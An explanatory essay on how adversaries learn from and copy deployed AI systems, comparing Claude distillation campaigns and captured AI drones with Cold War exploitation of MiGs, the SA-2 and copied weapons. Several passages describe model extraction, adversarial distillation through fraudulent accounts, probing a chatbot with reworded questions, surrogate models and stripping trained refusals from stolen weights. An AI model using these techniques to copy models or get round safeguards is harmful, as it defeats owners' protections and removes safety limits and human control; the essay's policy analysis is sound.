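# Deployed AI systems as intelligence targets: how adversaries learn from them and copy them

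## What an adversary can learn from a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is one in use outside the laboratory, such as a chatbot, a camera that reads number plates or the guidance system of a drone. Once it is deployed, people other than its owner can watch it, send it inputs or get hold of the machine that carries it. Armies have long acquired and tested foreign military equipment to learn how it works, how to defeat it or how to copy it, a practice now called materiel exploitation. AI systems can be studied in the same way, but copying them can be far easier. Anyone who has a model's files can duplicate them at almost no cost, without the factory that copying a tank requires.

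On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya attack drone hit a wall near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Other drones of the same kind failed to explode and stayed largely intact, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times. Each contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The minicomputers were not encrypted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, so Ukrainian investigators could examine the terrain images that kept the drones on course and the code that showed which kinds of object the developers had trained them to attack.

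In the other case, the adversaries typed prompts and read the replies, as any customer can, without capturing anything. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, reports that three Chinese AI laboratories held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in order to improve their own models with the answers. In September, three US government agencies named six Chinese companies in a warning about the same practice, MeriTalk reported.

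### Models, weights and where they run

A model, in machine learning, is a calculation that turns an input into an output: a photograph into the label "truck", or a question into a paragraph of text. Programmers do not write the rules by which it does this. They fix the general form of the calculation and leave a great many numbers in it open, and those numbers are the weights. In symbols,

*y* = *f*(*x*; *w*)

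where *x* is the input, *y* the output, *f* the form of the calculation and *w* the weights.

Training is the search for a good *w*. The developer usually starts with random weights, runs the calculation on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The developer repeats this for an enormous number of examples. Once the results are good enough, the developer usually freezes the weights, and using the model means computing *f* for an *x* that may never have appeared in training.

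Most of the money spent on a model goes into producing its weights, *w*. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), who leads a technology policy center at Georgetown University, puts the cost of creating a leading model at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, plus months of research by a world-class team. The weights are stored in a file of probably several terabytes, and a thief who obtains it gets the model's capabilities without that expense. The file does not show how its makers produced it, though. Toner lists training methods, datasets and chip designs as separate secrets, which outsiders have obtained by breaking into networks and insiders by taking documents.

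Access to a model's weights depends on where they are stored. A chatbot's weights stay on the company's servers, which receive the user's question, run the model and return only the answer. Businesses connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API). The company can log every request, block some of them, close an account or replace the model at short notice.

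A drone that has to fly through radio jamming cannot depend on a connection to a remote model, so its makers put the weights on board. *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) describes a Swedish startup's attack drones that run without outside communication, using a model small enough for the onboard computer. If one of these drones comes down without exploding, an enemy could recover the weights from it.

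An adversary can capture a machine without obtaining its AI model. Russian forces took apart a Hornet, an American-made strike drone used by Ukraine, but did not obtain the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. Some systems also split the work between the device and a distant server. Samuel White, a scholar of military law, points out in the Lieber Institute's *From War Booty to War Learning* (2026) that a captured platform may then contain only a fraction of the capability, while a captured server could yield many models but no weapons.

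### Three kinds of access and three uses

In terms of the formula, someone who observes a system sees some of its outputs *y*, produced from inputs that other people or the surroundings supplied, and often has to guess at *x*. Someone who queries the system chooses *x* and gets *y*, as many times as the owner or the circumstances allow. Systems without a keyboard can also be queried. For example, a soldier can query a drone by parking a plywood truck on a road to see whether the drone dives at it. Someone who holds the weights and enough of the software to run them can compute *y* for any *x*, look at the intermediate steps and change *w*.

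These kinds of access also differ in how much the owner can find out. Querying a company's servers leaves records. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using network addresses and the data attached to each request, and caught one laboratory, MiniMax, while it was still collecting. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An owner gets no such records from a model running on somebody else's computer, and cannot switch it off.

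An adversary can use what it learns in three ways. It can develop a countermeasure that makes the system fail or reduces its effect. It can copy the whole system or one of its abilities. It can also estimate what its opponent can do, which matters to planners even if nobody builds anything based on the estimate. The table shows these uses for each kind of access. Cells with the word "could" are illustrations, and the rest come from reported cases.

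| | Countermeasure | Copy | Estimate of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observing** | Russian analysts conclude from Hornet attacks and debris that nets over roads do not stop the drone and that interceptor drones work best. | A developer could train a chatbot on answers that a rival's customers have posted online. | Ukrainian officials note that a group of attacking drones transmits no radio signals, which suggests that no pilot is steering. |
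| **Querying** | A defender could show altered pictures to an image-recognition service until it mislabels one, then use the pattern as camouflage. | Three laboratories collect millions of Claude's answers to improve their own models. | A rival could give a chatbot a fixed examination and grade the answers. |
| **Holding the weights** | Investigators read in a drone's unencrypted files which objects it attacks, and so what to guard. | An army could retrain a captured recognition model and install it in a weapon of its own. | Russian engineers claim to have run a captured drone's software in a virtual environment to study its behavior. |

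An adversary can get a fair way towards a countermeasure by observing a deployed system, without access to its model weights. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) draws on Russian analyses of the drone, which were based on a large stock of debris and on observations of it in flight. The Russians had worked out that the drone usually follows roads at heights of up to 200 meters, that small arms seldom bring it down, and that interceptor drones work better against it.

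Observation is less reliable for estimates, because the observer sees only what the owner has so far chosen to do. Shumlianskyi writes that the Russian analysts put the Hornet's range at 130 to 145 kilometers when the drone had already struck 160 kilometers behind the front. A defence source told Janes (2026) in September that the range was over 200 kilometers. The manufacturer may have improved the drone in the meantime, but a range estimated from past attacks is only a minimum.

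The Zaporizhzhia drones show how further access firms up a guess. They sent no radio signals, and the wreckage had no antennas. As DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) argues, that evidence does not settle the matter, since an old-fashioned autopilot can also fly to preset coordinates in silence. Such an autopilot would have no use for an Nvidia module, so finding one made onboard targeting likelier. Only the readable code showed what the module was for. (This case fits the bottom row of the table a little loosely. The published accounts mention terrain images and code, and none mentions anyone running the recognition model itself.)

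The Russian claim about the Hornet deserves more caution. According to Life.ru's *Сон разума* (2026), the designer Dmitry Kuzyakin announced in December 2026 that engineers had broken into the drone's control system, watched it behave in a virtual environment and obtained its protocols, software libraries and data. Kuzyakin's organization develops drones for Russia, Life.ru receives Russian government money, and the article offers no evidence beyond Kuzyakin's word. Within hours, the military commentator Yuri Knutov said in Lenta.ru's *В России высказались о копировании технологий США* (2026) that Russia could use the break-in to tune its jammers to the drone's frequencies and to adapt the drone's machine vision for Russian military and space projects. The jamming would probably achieve less than Knutov hopes, because the Hornet can lock onto a target from a few hundred meters and finish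 the dive by itself, which Shumlianskyi says defeats most jammers mounted on vehicles.

Even an expert who has a wreck to examine can produce an estimate that is hard to use. Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) reports that in October Kuzyakin had dismissed the idea that the Hornet carries "smart AI", arguing that it follows a preset route and then searches for object types in a database. Janes's source said that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Both statements could be true of the same software. A program that has learned to pick out trucks from a list of object types is a model in the sense given above, even if a rival designer finds it unimpressive.

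Holding a model's weights differs most from older kinds of capture when it comes to copying. White observes for the Lieber Institute that a captured tank can be repaired or upgraded but is still recognizably the same tank. A new owner can retrain a captured model on different data and fit it to a weapon unrelated to its original one, so the model's military value may grow after capture.

### Terms for copying and probing

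Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In adversarial distillation, someone distills another owner's model without permission, usually to build a rival.

Model extraction means using a model's answers to reconstruct its parameters (also called weights) or its behavior. The attacker may recover some of the actual numbers in *w*, which is the strict form, or find different numbers that give much the same answers, which is the looser form.

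Behavioral probing means giving a system chosen inputs, or staging situations for it, to learn how it responds. Examples include the plywood truck and asking a chatbot the same question in forty wordings to see which ones it will answer.

An adversary can build a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target system, to study the target's weaknesses offline. This is useful when queries to the real system are limited or would attract attention. It relies on inputs that fool the surrogate also fooling the target, which experiments show does not always happen.

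Safety properties are the behaviors and limits that keep a model from causing harm, such as refusing dangerous requests. They are distinct from external safeguards, such as input filters, account checks and usage monitoring, which are not part of the model's weights.

### What is in dispute

Anthropic and Toner differ on how much copying spreads capability. Anthropic holds that the rapid progress of the laboratories it caught depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models. Toner accepts that there is strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason they keep pace and finds its contribution unclear from public information. In Toner's account, distillation can speed up or replace certain stages of developing a model, but it is not a way to steal a whole model. Anthropic has the best view of the traffic, but it also has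 a commercial interest in the question. The size of the effect matters for policy because a rival that can copy cheaply has much less to gain from inventing things itself and is hurt much less by being denied them.

A copied AI system may lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic considers illicitly distilled models unlikely to retain them, although its announcement includes no test of such a model. The concern is still plausible, for reasons that depend on how the copy is made. Safeguards that run outside the model stay on the owner's servers in either case. Stolen weights keep any refusals trained into them, but the new owner can try to remove these with further training. A student model learns to refuse only to the extent that the answers it trains on include refusals or its developer adds them. Copying a weapon's model could also remove human control. Shumlianskyi describes a Hornet operator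 who sees the detected targets on a screen and decides which to attack, but an army that extracted the drone's recognition model could put it in a drone with no operator.

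## How captured and observed weapons revealed their weaknesses

The Ukrainian investigators who read the files in an unexploded Molniya were doing work that was routine for the US government by the 1960s. Most of the American records on this work, known as materiel exploitation, stayed secret for decades. The National Security Archive's *From Captured MiGs to Space "Junk"* (2018), compiled by James David, a curator at the Smithsonian's air and space museum, collects declassified records that cover the process from the first request for an item to the finished report.

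### The exploitation cycle

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), founded in 1961, kept a ranked list of the exact items it wanted, called the Foreign Materials Requirements Listing. To obtain one, it sent a Specific Intelligence Collection Request to the armed services and the CIA. When an item arrived, the DIA assigned it to one of the services for technical analysis. Engineers took it apart, measured it and identified its materials. If it still worked, the service could then test it against its own equipment. Officers and engineers used the results to develop tactics or countermeasures, which then had to reach the people who would need them in combat.

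Acquisition depended a good deal on luck. Armies captured equipment in battle, pilots defected with their aircraft, and governments that had fallen out with Moscow handed over equipment it had sold them. Visiting scientists and diplomats picked up smaller items. Some items could be bought. One memo is a request for $100,000 to buy a Soviet Minsk-2 computer through the CIA. The country holding the equipment could also limit how others examined it. When a Polish MiG-15 landed in Denmark, the Danish government refused to allow test flights and gave the British and American examiners five days.

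Analysis did not keep up with acquisition. Over two years in the 1950s, the CIA's office for Soviet material acquired 1,815 items. Government laboratories and private contractors analyzed 922 of them. The armed services acquired another 2,398 items in the same period, but no figure survives for how many were examined. In fiscal year 1960, the CIA office acquired 423 items and published 98 reports. A draft reply to President Kennedy's intelligence advisers, written after October 1961, conceded that the government needed both more items and faster analysis.

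The MiG-15, the Soviet-built jet fighter of the Korean War, shows how much analysts can learn from a wreck. In April 1951 American forces salvaged a few parts from one that had crashed. In July another came down off the west coast of North Korea, and American, British and South Korean forces recovered almost the whole aircraft. The parts from both crashes went to the Air Technical Intelligence Center in Dayton, Ohio, which learned about the fighter's engine, materials and construction. But nobody could fly the salvaged MiG against an American fighter, and that is the test pilots most need in order to learn how to beat an aircraft.

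### Have Doughnut: the MiG-21 in Nevada

On August 16, 1966, Captain Munir Radfa of the Iraqi air force flew a MiG-21, a front-line Soviet fighter of the 1960s, to Israel. Israeli agents had offered him $1 million, citizenship and a job, and had agreed to smuggle his family out of Iraq, according to the National Archives' *Throw a Nickel on the Grass and Have a Doughnut*. Israeli pilots tested the aircraft first. In May 1967 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, began to argue that the United States should evaluate it too, and in January 1968 Israel agreed to lend it. In exchange, Israel began to receive F-4 Phantoms, the leading American fighter of the time, which the United States had been reluctant to sell.

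The loan lasted from January 23 to April 8, 1968, according to Richelson (2013), who edited a collection of records on Area 51, the secret Nevada airfield where the tests took place. The project was code-named Have Doughnut, and its tactical findings are in the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Have Doughnut-Tactical* (1969). That report also suggests why a MiG-21 was obtainable. The agency counted 2,299 of them worldwide, and nearly half belonged to countries other than the Soviet Union, each with pilots who might defect.

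The MiG made 102 flights, totaling 77 hours over 40 days of flying, according to the official report quoted in Aviation Archives' *The U. S. Air Force “Have Doughnut” Project* (2018). The testers planned as if every flight might be the last, so they gave priority to mock combat against the F-4 and the F-105, which were meeting MiGs over North Vietnam. Precise performance measurements came next, followed by mock combat against other aircraft types. Since the testers had no spare parts, they towed the jet to the runway to save its tires and brakes. They also made wooden mounts for the wings and hung American training missiles on them so the MiG would fly as it did when armed.

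To compare acceleration, the MiG and an American aircraft flew side by side at the same speed, and both pilots opened their throttles at the same moment. At 10,000 feet, without afterburners, an F-4 went from 300 to 450 knots in 38 seconds, while the MiG took 51. Mock combat started one-on-one, with set positions and a set sequence of maneuvers, and later pitted the MiG against two and then four opponents. The opponents came from the Air Force and the Navy and included the F-100, F-104, F-106, F-111, F-5, F-8, A-4, A-6, A-7 and a B-52 bomber. Cameras over the MiG pilot's shoulder filmed the instruments.

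The testers found a fast, reliable and very agile fighter with several faults that an opponent could use:

- The gunsight failed in hard turns. Above 3 g, when the turn presses the pilot down with three times the normal force of gravity, the aiming mark slid off the bottom of the windscreen. The cannon carried only 60 rounds, and firing it made the mark shake.
- The MiG could turn more tightly than an F-4 at any given speed, but it lost speed faster in doing so. After half a circle the F-4 was on average 70 knots faster.
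- Below 15,000 feet the airframe began to shake violently as it approached 595 knots (about 1,100 kilometers per hour), until the pilot could no longer read the instruments.
- The seat and the narrow canopy hid a 50-degree cone behind the aircraft from the pilot.
- The engine needed 14 seconds to go from idle to full power.

The advice to pilots followed from these faults, and it differed by aircraft.

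| American aircraft | Compared with the MiG-21 | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| F-4 | Accelerates better and keeps its speed in turns, but cannot turn as tightly | Bring the fight below 15,000 feet, stay above 450 knots, climb and dive instead of circling, and approach through the blind cone |
| F-105 | About equal in acceleration at low altitude, worse in turns | Attack only from behind, make one pass, and leave at more than 595 knots |
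| F-111 | Worse in turns at every altitude, and loses too much energy in long maneuvers | Avoid maneuvering fights and accelerate away at the first sign of attack |
| F-5 | About equal in turns, but much slower at high altitude | Fight if necessary, and play the part of the MiG-21 in training |
| B-66 | An easy target | Fly only with a fighter escort where MiGs are likely |

The last piece of advice was, in effect, to use the F-5 as a surrogate for the MiG-21. The F-5 behaved much like a MiG-21 up to 1.2 times the speed of sound, so a squadron could practice with it without ever seeing the real aircraft. Above that speed, the two aircraft no longer behaved alike.

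The testers reported "basic agreement" between their results and earlier estimates of the MiG-21, which analysts had based on observation and secondhand reports. They also confirmed the tactics that American pilots already used. But the analysts' charts overstated the MiG's ability to sustain a turn by about a quarter of a g. The available data also favored the MiG in a zoom, a climb that trades speed for height, whereas in the tests the F-4 did better at altitudes up to 35,000 feet. Someone watching from another aircraft could hardly have discovered the fault in the gunsight. The Air Force's testers concluded that publications and intelligence reports "could never substitute" for flying the aircraft, and asked for more foreign aircraft. Two MiG-17s followed in 1969 and made 224 flights between them.

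The tests' contribution to the war is harder to judge. John Lowery, a former fighter pilot, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Have Doughnut* (2010) that the knowledge "surely contributed" to American success. He notes that the Air Force's last MiG kill, in January 1973, came after an F-4 crew had maneuvered behind a MiG-21 as the testers advised. A North Vietnamese ace also confirmed the central point, telling an American interviewer that the American fighters were faster, so the MiGs had to make them turn.

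The MiG's faults mattered less than one would expect. According to Hankins (2013), a master's thesis on the air war, the Air Force's ratio of kills to losses got worse when air combat resumed in 1972, while the Navy's new training proved effective. But in the last three months of that campaign, a ground radar system improved American results more than the Navy's training had. The MiGs' tactics may explain this. According to NDU Press (2020), in 1967 ground controllers began directing MiG-21s to climb up behind American formations and make a single fast pass. Lowery writes that in 80 percent of North Vietnamese kills, the victims did not know they were under attack. Pilots who never saw the MiG could not exploit its poor gunsight, so a warning from ground radar was worth more to them than a set of maneuvers.

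### What secrecy cost

The DIA's tactical report is dated August 1, 1969, almost sixteen months after the aircraft went back, and its classification barred release to foreigners. Some findings spread sooner by word of mouth. Aviation Trivia (2010), a blog that draws on a history of the American MiG squadrons, reports that they spread through the instructors at the Air Force's Fighter Weapons School and through Topgun, the Navy's new school for fighter crews. Topgun's instructors gained access to the secret MiGs through a Navy test squadron, according to Remembered Sky's *Scream of Eagles*.

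The first Topgun class, in March 1969, had eight students. Dan Pedersen, who ran the school at the start, recalls that its job was to teach pilots to teach other pilots, so the eight went back to their squadrons to pass on what they had learned. This was a sensible way to spread secret findings, because an instructor can teach a maneuver without revealing where it came from, but it was slow.

Most American crews had no chance to fly against a real MiG until 1977, when the Air Force set up a squadron of them in Nevada under the name Constant Peg. By 1988 it had flown more than 15,000 sorties and trained almost 6,000 aircrew, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *CONSTANT PEG*. An F-15 pilot who took part in 1984 recalls in Hush-Kit's *My fight with secret MiGs* (2020) that officers forbade participants to mention it afterwards, even to members of their own squadron. The pilot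 says the secrecy served more to hide how the United States had got the MiGs than to hide the aircraft themselves.

Keeping a few captured aircraft in the air was dangerous and expensive too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Constant Peg* (2007) gives an accident rate of 100 per 100,000 flying hours, far above that of American aircraft. The mechanics had no manuals and few parts. When they ran short of brakes for the MiG-21, they sent out worn ones to be copied, and six weeks later they received new brakes that reproduced the wear.

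Secrecy could keep a finding from being used at all. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, often overheard North Vietnamese messages about MiG flights. Delmar Lang, an analyst at the agency, offered to combine the intercepts with ground radar to give pilots a better picture of where the MiGs were, as Lang had done in Korea. Agency and Air Force leaders repeatedly turned the offer down, according to From Balloons to Drones' *#AirWarVietnam*, and most fighter pilots never knew the intercepts existed.

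### The SA-2: countermeasures from partial knowledge

The SA-2 was a Soviet surface-to-air missile. A ground radar, which NATO called Fan Song, tracked the target, and its crew's equipment steered the missile by radio. *Wild Weasel versus SA 2 DTIC Paper Thesis* (2023), a republished thesis, recounts how the US Air Force responded after the missile's first combat firing over North Vietnam in 1965. The Air Force sent aircraft built to jam radars, fitted jamming pods to its fighters and borrowed a Navy missile that homes on radar transmissions. These countermeasures all work on transmitted signals, so an engineer building them needs to know the signals' frequencies and form but doesn't need a missile to take apart.

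An early CIA article on the SA-2 missile relied, as far as David can determine, on sources other than captured parts. According to a later declassified memo, CIA information helped produce countermeasures that had reduced losses over North Vietnam. The published summary gives no loss rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The same memo still gave very high priority to getting more technical data, especially on the Fan Song radar. Even after the CIA obtained some of the missile's guidance antennas, many details remained unknown, and another declassified memo listed the major components it had yet to find.

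The analysts had good reason to keep looking, because a jammer designed from recorded signals may fail against a signal the enemy has not yet used. Analysts can learn from the radar itself which other signals it can produce.

In June 1967 Israel captured an enormous amount of Soviet equipment in the Six-Day War, SA-2 components included. The Americans called their project to study it MEXPO and planned it with the Israelis in phases:

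- In Phase A, joint American and Israeli teams examined the equipment in Israel.
- In Phase B, the two countries would study selected items together in the United States.
- In Phase C, Israel would give or sell certain items to the United States.

The plan moved slowly. American teams at first saw only lower-priority items. When they reached the SA-2 components, the Israelis resisted letting the components leave the country, and the vans that housed the Fan Song's radar and computer were too damaged to use. According to a later memo, the teams had finished Phase A for many items and expected to complete the rest in 1968, but had set no dates for Phases B and C. More than two years after the SA-2's first combat firing, the United States still wanted a complete system, or at least its main electronics, to test at home. Richelson writes that testing of Soviet radars began at Area 51 in November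 1970, and that a complex of genuine systems and replicas grew up there.

### Learning without capture

During a test flight, a missile sends its engineers measurements, called telemetry, by radio so that they can see what went right and wrong. Anyone within range who has a suitable receiver can record the transmission too. American ships, aircraft, ground stations and, from the 1960s, satellites recorded Soviet telemetry, and David calls their work essential to determining how Soviet missiles and spacecraft performed. Photographs supplied the dimensions of the missiles and spacecraft.

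The methods could also support one another. When the Soviet Union began firing long-range missiles into the mid-Pacific in the early 1960s, it sent ships to collect the telemetry. The United States sent ships and aircraft to estimate the size and performance of the parts that carried the warheads. It was also developing a deep-sea vehicle to recover their remains from the ocean floor.

An adversary can't record an air defense radar's signals until the crew switches it on. An air force can provoke crews into doing so by sending an aircraft or an unmanned decoy toward the defended area. If the crews search for the intruder and track it, other aircraft at a safer distance can record the signals and work out where they come from. This is querying, in the terms of the previous section, and the air force can lose an aircraft doing it. The recordings may also be incomplete, since armies avoid using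 some operating modes, called wartime reserve modes, in peacetime so that adversaries can't record them.

Testers who had the equipment itself could investigate such questions without the risk. During Have Doughnut, they flew an American reconnaissance jet in front of the MiG and released chaff from it, strips of material that reflect radar. The MiG's radar locked onto the chaff instead of the jet.

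### Which steps have a counterpart for AI

An AI system sold as a service is far easier to acquire than Radfa's aircraft was. Israel lent the plane to the United States seventeen months after his defection, in exchange for fighters. A customer can open an account with a chatbot company and start sending questions the same day. A model inside a weapon is still hard to acquire, because somebody has to capture the weapon first.

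Technical analysis carries over less well to AI models. An engineer who sits in a MiG-21 can see that the seat and canopy block the view to the rear, but an analyst who has all of a model's weights usually cannot tell from them why it mistakes a tractor for a tank. The analyst mostly has to find the model's weaknesses by testing it.

AI systems are much easier to test than captured weapons. The Have Doughnut team had only one aircraft and planned its 102 flights to avoid breaking it. An analyst who has a model's weights can run many identical copies at once, give them millions of inputs and start again after every failure. A customer who can only send queries has to pay for them and risks losing the account, but can still run far more tests than the Have Doughnut team could, as the millions of exchanges in the Anthropic case show. These queries also leave the model's owner a record of what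 the customer asked, whereas a crew that switches on its radar for a decoy knows only that something flew toward it.

Findings about an AI model may not last as long as findings about a captured aircraft. The Soviet Union could not quickly refit more than two thousand MiG-21s, many of them in foreign hands, and the testers' advice from 1968 still held in 1973. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it overnight without telling anyone. The new version may share the old one's weakness, but an adversary has to test again to find out. Drones fall in between, because their owner can write an update just as quickly but has to install it on every machine. Until a drone is updated, what an enemy learned from a captured one still applies to it.

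Knowledge of a model's weakness can also be shared faster. The Air Force took years to give thousands of pilots practice against MiGs, while an input that makes a model fail fits in a text message or an image file. Attackers must still choose between using a weakness and keeping it secret, and quick updates make that choice harder. If the owner notices the first attack and corrects the model, the attacker may get to use the weakness only once. This is a reason to tell few people about it and save it for an important occasion.

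## Copying captured weapons, and where it failed

Engineers who take a captured weapon apart to find its faults can also try to copy it, which is called reverse engineering. Copying a weapon is harder than testing it. The Have Doughnut pilots could learn to beat a MiG-21 without knowing which alloys were in its wings, but manufacturers would need to know that and thousands of similar details to build one. The Soviet Union copied an American bomber in the 1940s and an American missile around 1960, and the United States recently copied an Iranian drone.

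| Copy | What the engineers had | Time taken | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-4, from the American B-29 bomber | Three repairable aircraft and the wreck of another | About two years from Stalin's order to the first flight in May 1947 | Engines, guns, radio, thickness of the metal | 847 built by 1952 |
| K-13, from the American Sidewinder missile | At least one missile from an air battle in 1958 | About three years, with service from 1961 | Little at first | Wide use on Soviet-built fighters, and a Chinese copy of the copy |
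| LUCAS, from the Iranian Shahed-136 drone | A drone captured a few years before 2025 | A few years, by way of a target drone | Size, payload and range, all reduced | Combat use from February 2026 |

### Three copies that worked

During the Second World War, the United States twice refused Soviet requests for B-29s, the long-range bombers that were attacking Japan. In 1944, several B-29s made emergency landings on Soviet territory. Because the Soviet Union was neutral in the war against Japan, it interned the aircraft. It sent three of them to Andrei Tupolev's design bureau in Moscow. Tupolev's engineers dismantled one, used another for test flights and training, and kept the third intact to check their work against.

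Stalin told Tupolev to duplicate the B-29 instead of continuing with his bureau's own bomber. The work involved 900 factories and research institutes and required 105,000 drawings. Soviet mills rolled aluminum in metric thicknesses, none of which matched the American sheets, so the engineers had to rework much of the structure, bring new alloys into production and accept smaller margins of strength. Even so, the prototype weighed only 340 kilograms more than a B-29, a difference of less than 1 percent. Officials resisted any departure from the original, and Leonid Kerber, Tupolev's deputy, recalled that engineers needed a senior general's permission to use Soviet parachutes.

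The engines were the main part of the B-29 that Tupolev did not need to copy. Soviet factories had been building an American Wright engine under license since the 1930s, and their designers had developed it into one powerful enough for the new bomber. The Soviet Union could copy the aircraft quickly partly because its industry could already make one of the hardest components.

The Tu-4 could have reached Chicago or Los Angeles on a one-way flight, which alarmed the US Air Force. But it entered large-scale service only in 1949, five years after the first B-29s landed, and the Soviet air force began replacing it with a jet bomber in 1954.

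The Sidewinder is a missile that homes on the heat of an enemy aircraft. Taiwanese pilots fired it at Chinese fighters in September 1958, and according to the usual account, one missile lodged in a MiG without exploding and the plane flew home with it. China eventually passed a Sidewinder to Soviet engineers, who kept its layout and 127-millimeter diameter in their K-13. The K-13 also had the early Sidewinder's main limitation. The pilot had to fire from behind the target, where the missile could detect the hot exhaust. Gennady Sokolovsky, an engineer in the Soviet missile bureau, later compared the captured Sidewinder to a university course in building missiles. The bureau went on to make a longer, radar-guided version of the K-13.

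The Shahed-136 is a propeller-driven drone that flies to a target and explodes. Russia has used it in large numbers against Ukraine. Simkins (2026), in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*, traces LUCAS, the American version, to the FLM 136, a target drone that the Arizona company SpektreWorks built so that American forces could practice against Shaheds. Before it became a weapon, LUCAS was thus a stand-in for an enemy one, as the F-5 had been for the MiG-21.

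LUCAS is a looser copy than the Tu-4. Simkins gives the FLM 136 a maximum takeoff weight of 180 pounds, a payload of 40 pounds and a range of about 500 miles. Published figures for the Shahed are a weight of roughly 440 pounds, a 110-pound warhead and a range of up to 1,600 miles. The Americans most closely reproduced the idea of a long-range weapon cheap enough to use in quantity. A LUCAS costs about $35,000, the same as Simkins's average for a Shahed, while a Tomahawk cruise missile costs around $2.5 million.

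US Central Command confirmed that its forces first used LUCAS in combat on February 28, 2026, in strikes on Iran. The headline of Prentis (2026), *The American Shahed*, dates the first American use of one-way drones against Iran to July, but the strikes Central Command confirmed were earlier. It is hard to say how well the drone has performed. In March the head of Central Command called it "indispensable" but declined to name its targets. In October Iran's army said it had shot one down over the port of Bandar Abbas, and Iranian state media published a photograph of the wreckage (DeCamp, 2026, *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone*). The United States had not confirmed the loss. If the claim is true, Iranian engineers can now examine an American copy of their own drone.

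### Why the most advanced weapons are harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that countries that are behind have much less of an advantage in copying today's most advanced weapons than they had in copying weapons before the First World War. Scholars of international relations have long assumed that such countries have an advantage because copying costs less than inventing. Gilli and Gilli think copying is worthwhile only when the copier's industry already has most of the abilities it needs and the inventor's know-how spreads easily, and that growing complexity has undermined both conditions.

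A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 ran on 5.6 million. Each added part or line of code can interfere with others, and a tiny defect can spoil the result. A stealth aircraft, which is shaped and coated to be hard for radar to detect, loses its advantage if three screw heads stick out by less than an eighth of an inch.

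The Gillis call an industry's ability to take in and use foreign knowledge its absorptive capacity. It depends on laboratories, test sites, machine tools and trained workers. A spy ring in the US Navy gave the Soviet Union information on making American submarines' quiet propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to cut them.

Some of the know-how is also tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and cannot fully write it down. When the United States tried to refurbish its nuclear warheads, it could not reproduce a material code-named Fogbank that it had made in the 1980s, because few records existed and nearly all the experts had left. Relearning the process took ten years and more than $90 million. No single person holds all the tacit knowledge behind a modern weapon. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could explain only a fraction of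 it.

The Gillis test the argument by comparing two rising powers, one of which is Germany before the First World War. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany matched it within three to five years, although its navy had started late and neglected important technologies. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

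China had far more help in copying the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. According to the Gillis, its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data that included designs of American stealth fighters, and it obtained the remains of an F-117 stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia in 1999. Russian specialists had also taught Chinese workers to assemble a modern fighter. But China's J-20, begun in the late 1990s, entered service only in 2017, with engines too weak for sustained supersonic flight without afterburners. China spent about $22 billion on combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015, but an engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test.

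Copying also didn't save much money. The Gillis say the J-20 costs 14 to 20 percent less than the F-22, though the prices they quote, $100 to 120 million against $143 million, give a difference of 16 to 30 percent. Either way, the saving is modest for an aircraft they consider inferior.

Copying a weapon can be expensive even for the country that designed it. The United States stopped producing the F-22 in 2011, and six years later the Air Force estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion before buying any aircraft. That sum would have to cover tools and suppliers as well as recovering lost skills, so it shows how much of a weapon lies outside its blueprints, but not how much of that is tacit knowledge.

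The evidence on the J-20 is thinner than that on German battleships. Some of it comes from anonymous sources, and the Gillis infer the state of the aircraft's radar software from reported trouble with its flight controls. But a June 2026 analysis by Major Derek Ecklebe of the US Air Force supports a similar conclusion. He finds that China reproduced features of the F-35 in its newer J-35 but put hardware ahead of adaptable software and tactics, according to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026). Ecklebe also describes engine problems that still limit how often the J-20 can fly.

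The Gillis list Stalin's Soviet Union among the countries that could copy foreign weapons easily. It did copy the B-29 quickly, as the Tu-4, but only a state able to redirect 900 factories and institutes could have done it that way.

### The replies

Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, accepts the argument for stealth but doubts that it covers most weapons. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), he points out that many industrialized countries can make cruise and ballistic missiles, and that whether they do is largely their choice. He also thinks the Dreadnought is a poor match for a stealth fighter, because the ship's builders combined existing technologies, and Japan and the United States had arrived at the same idea earlier. Guided munitions would be a closer modern equivalent, and China has mastered those better than stealth.

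Farley also complains that the Gillis leave out law and trade. Export controls and patents keep countries from buying what they cannot make, while the arms trade can spread skills better than spying does, because the seller cooperates. The submarine propeller case supports this point. The Soviet Union lacked accurate milling machines, so in the 1980s it bought them from a Japanese company, in breach of Western export controls.

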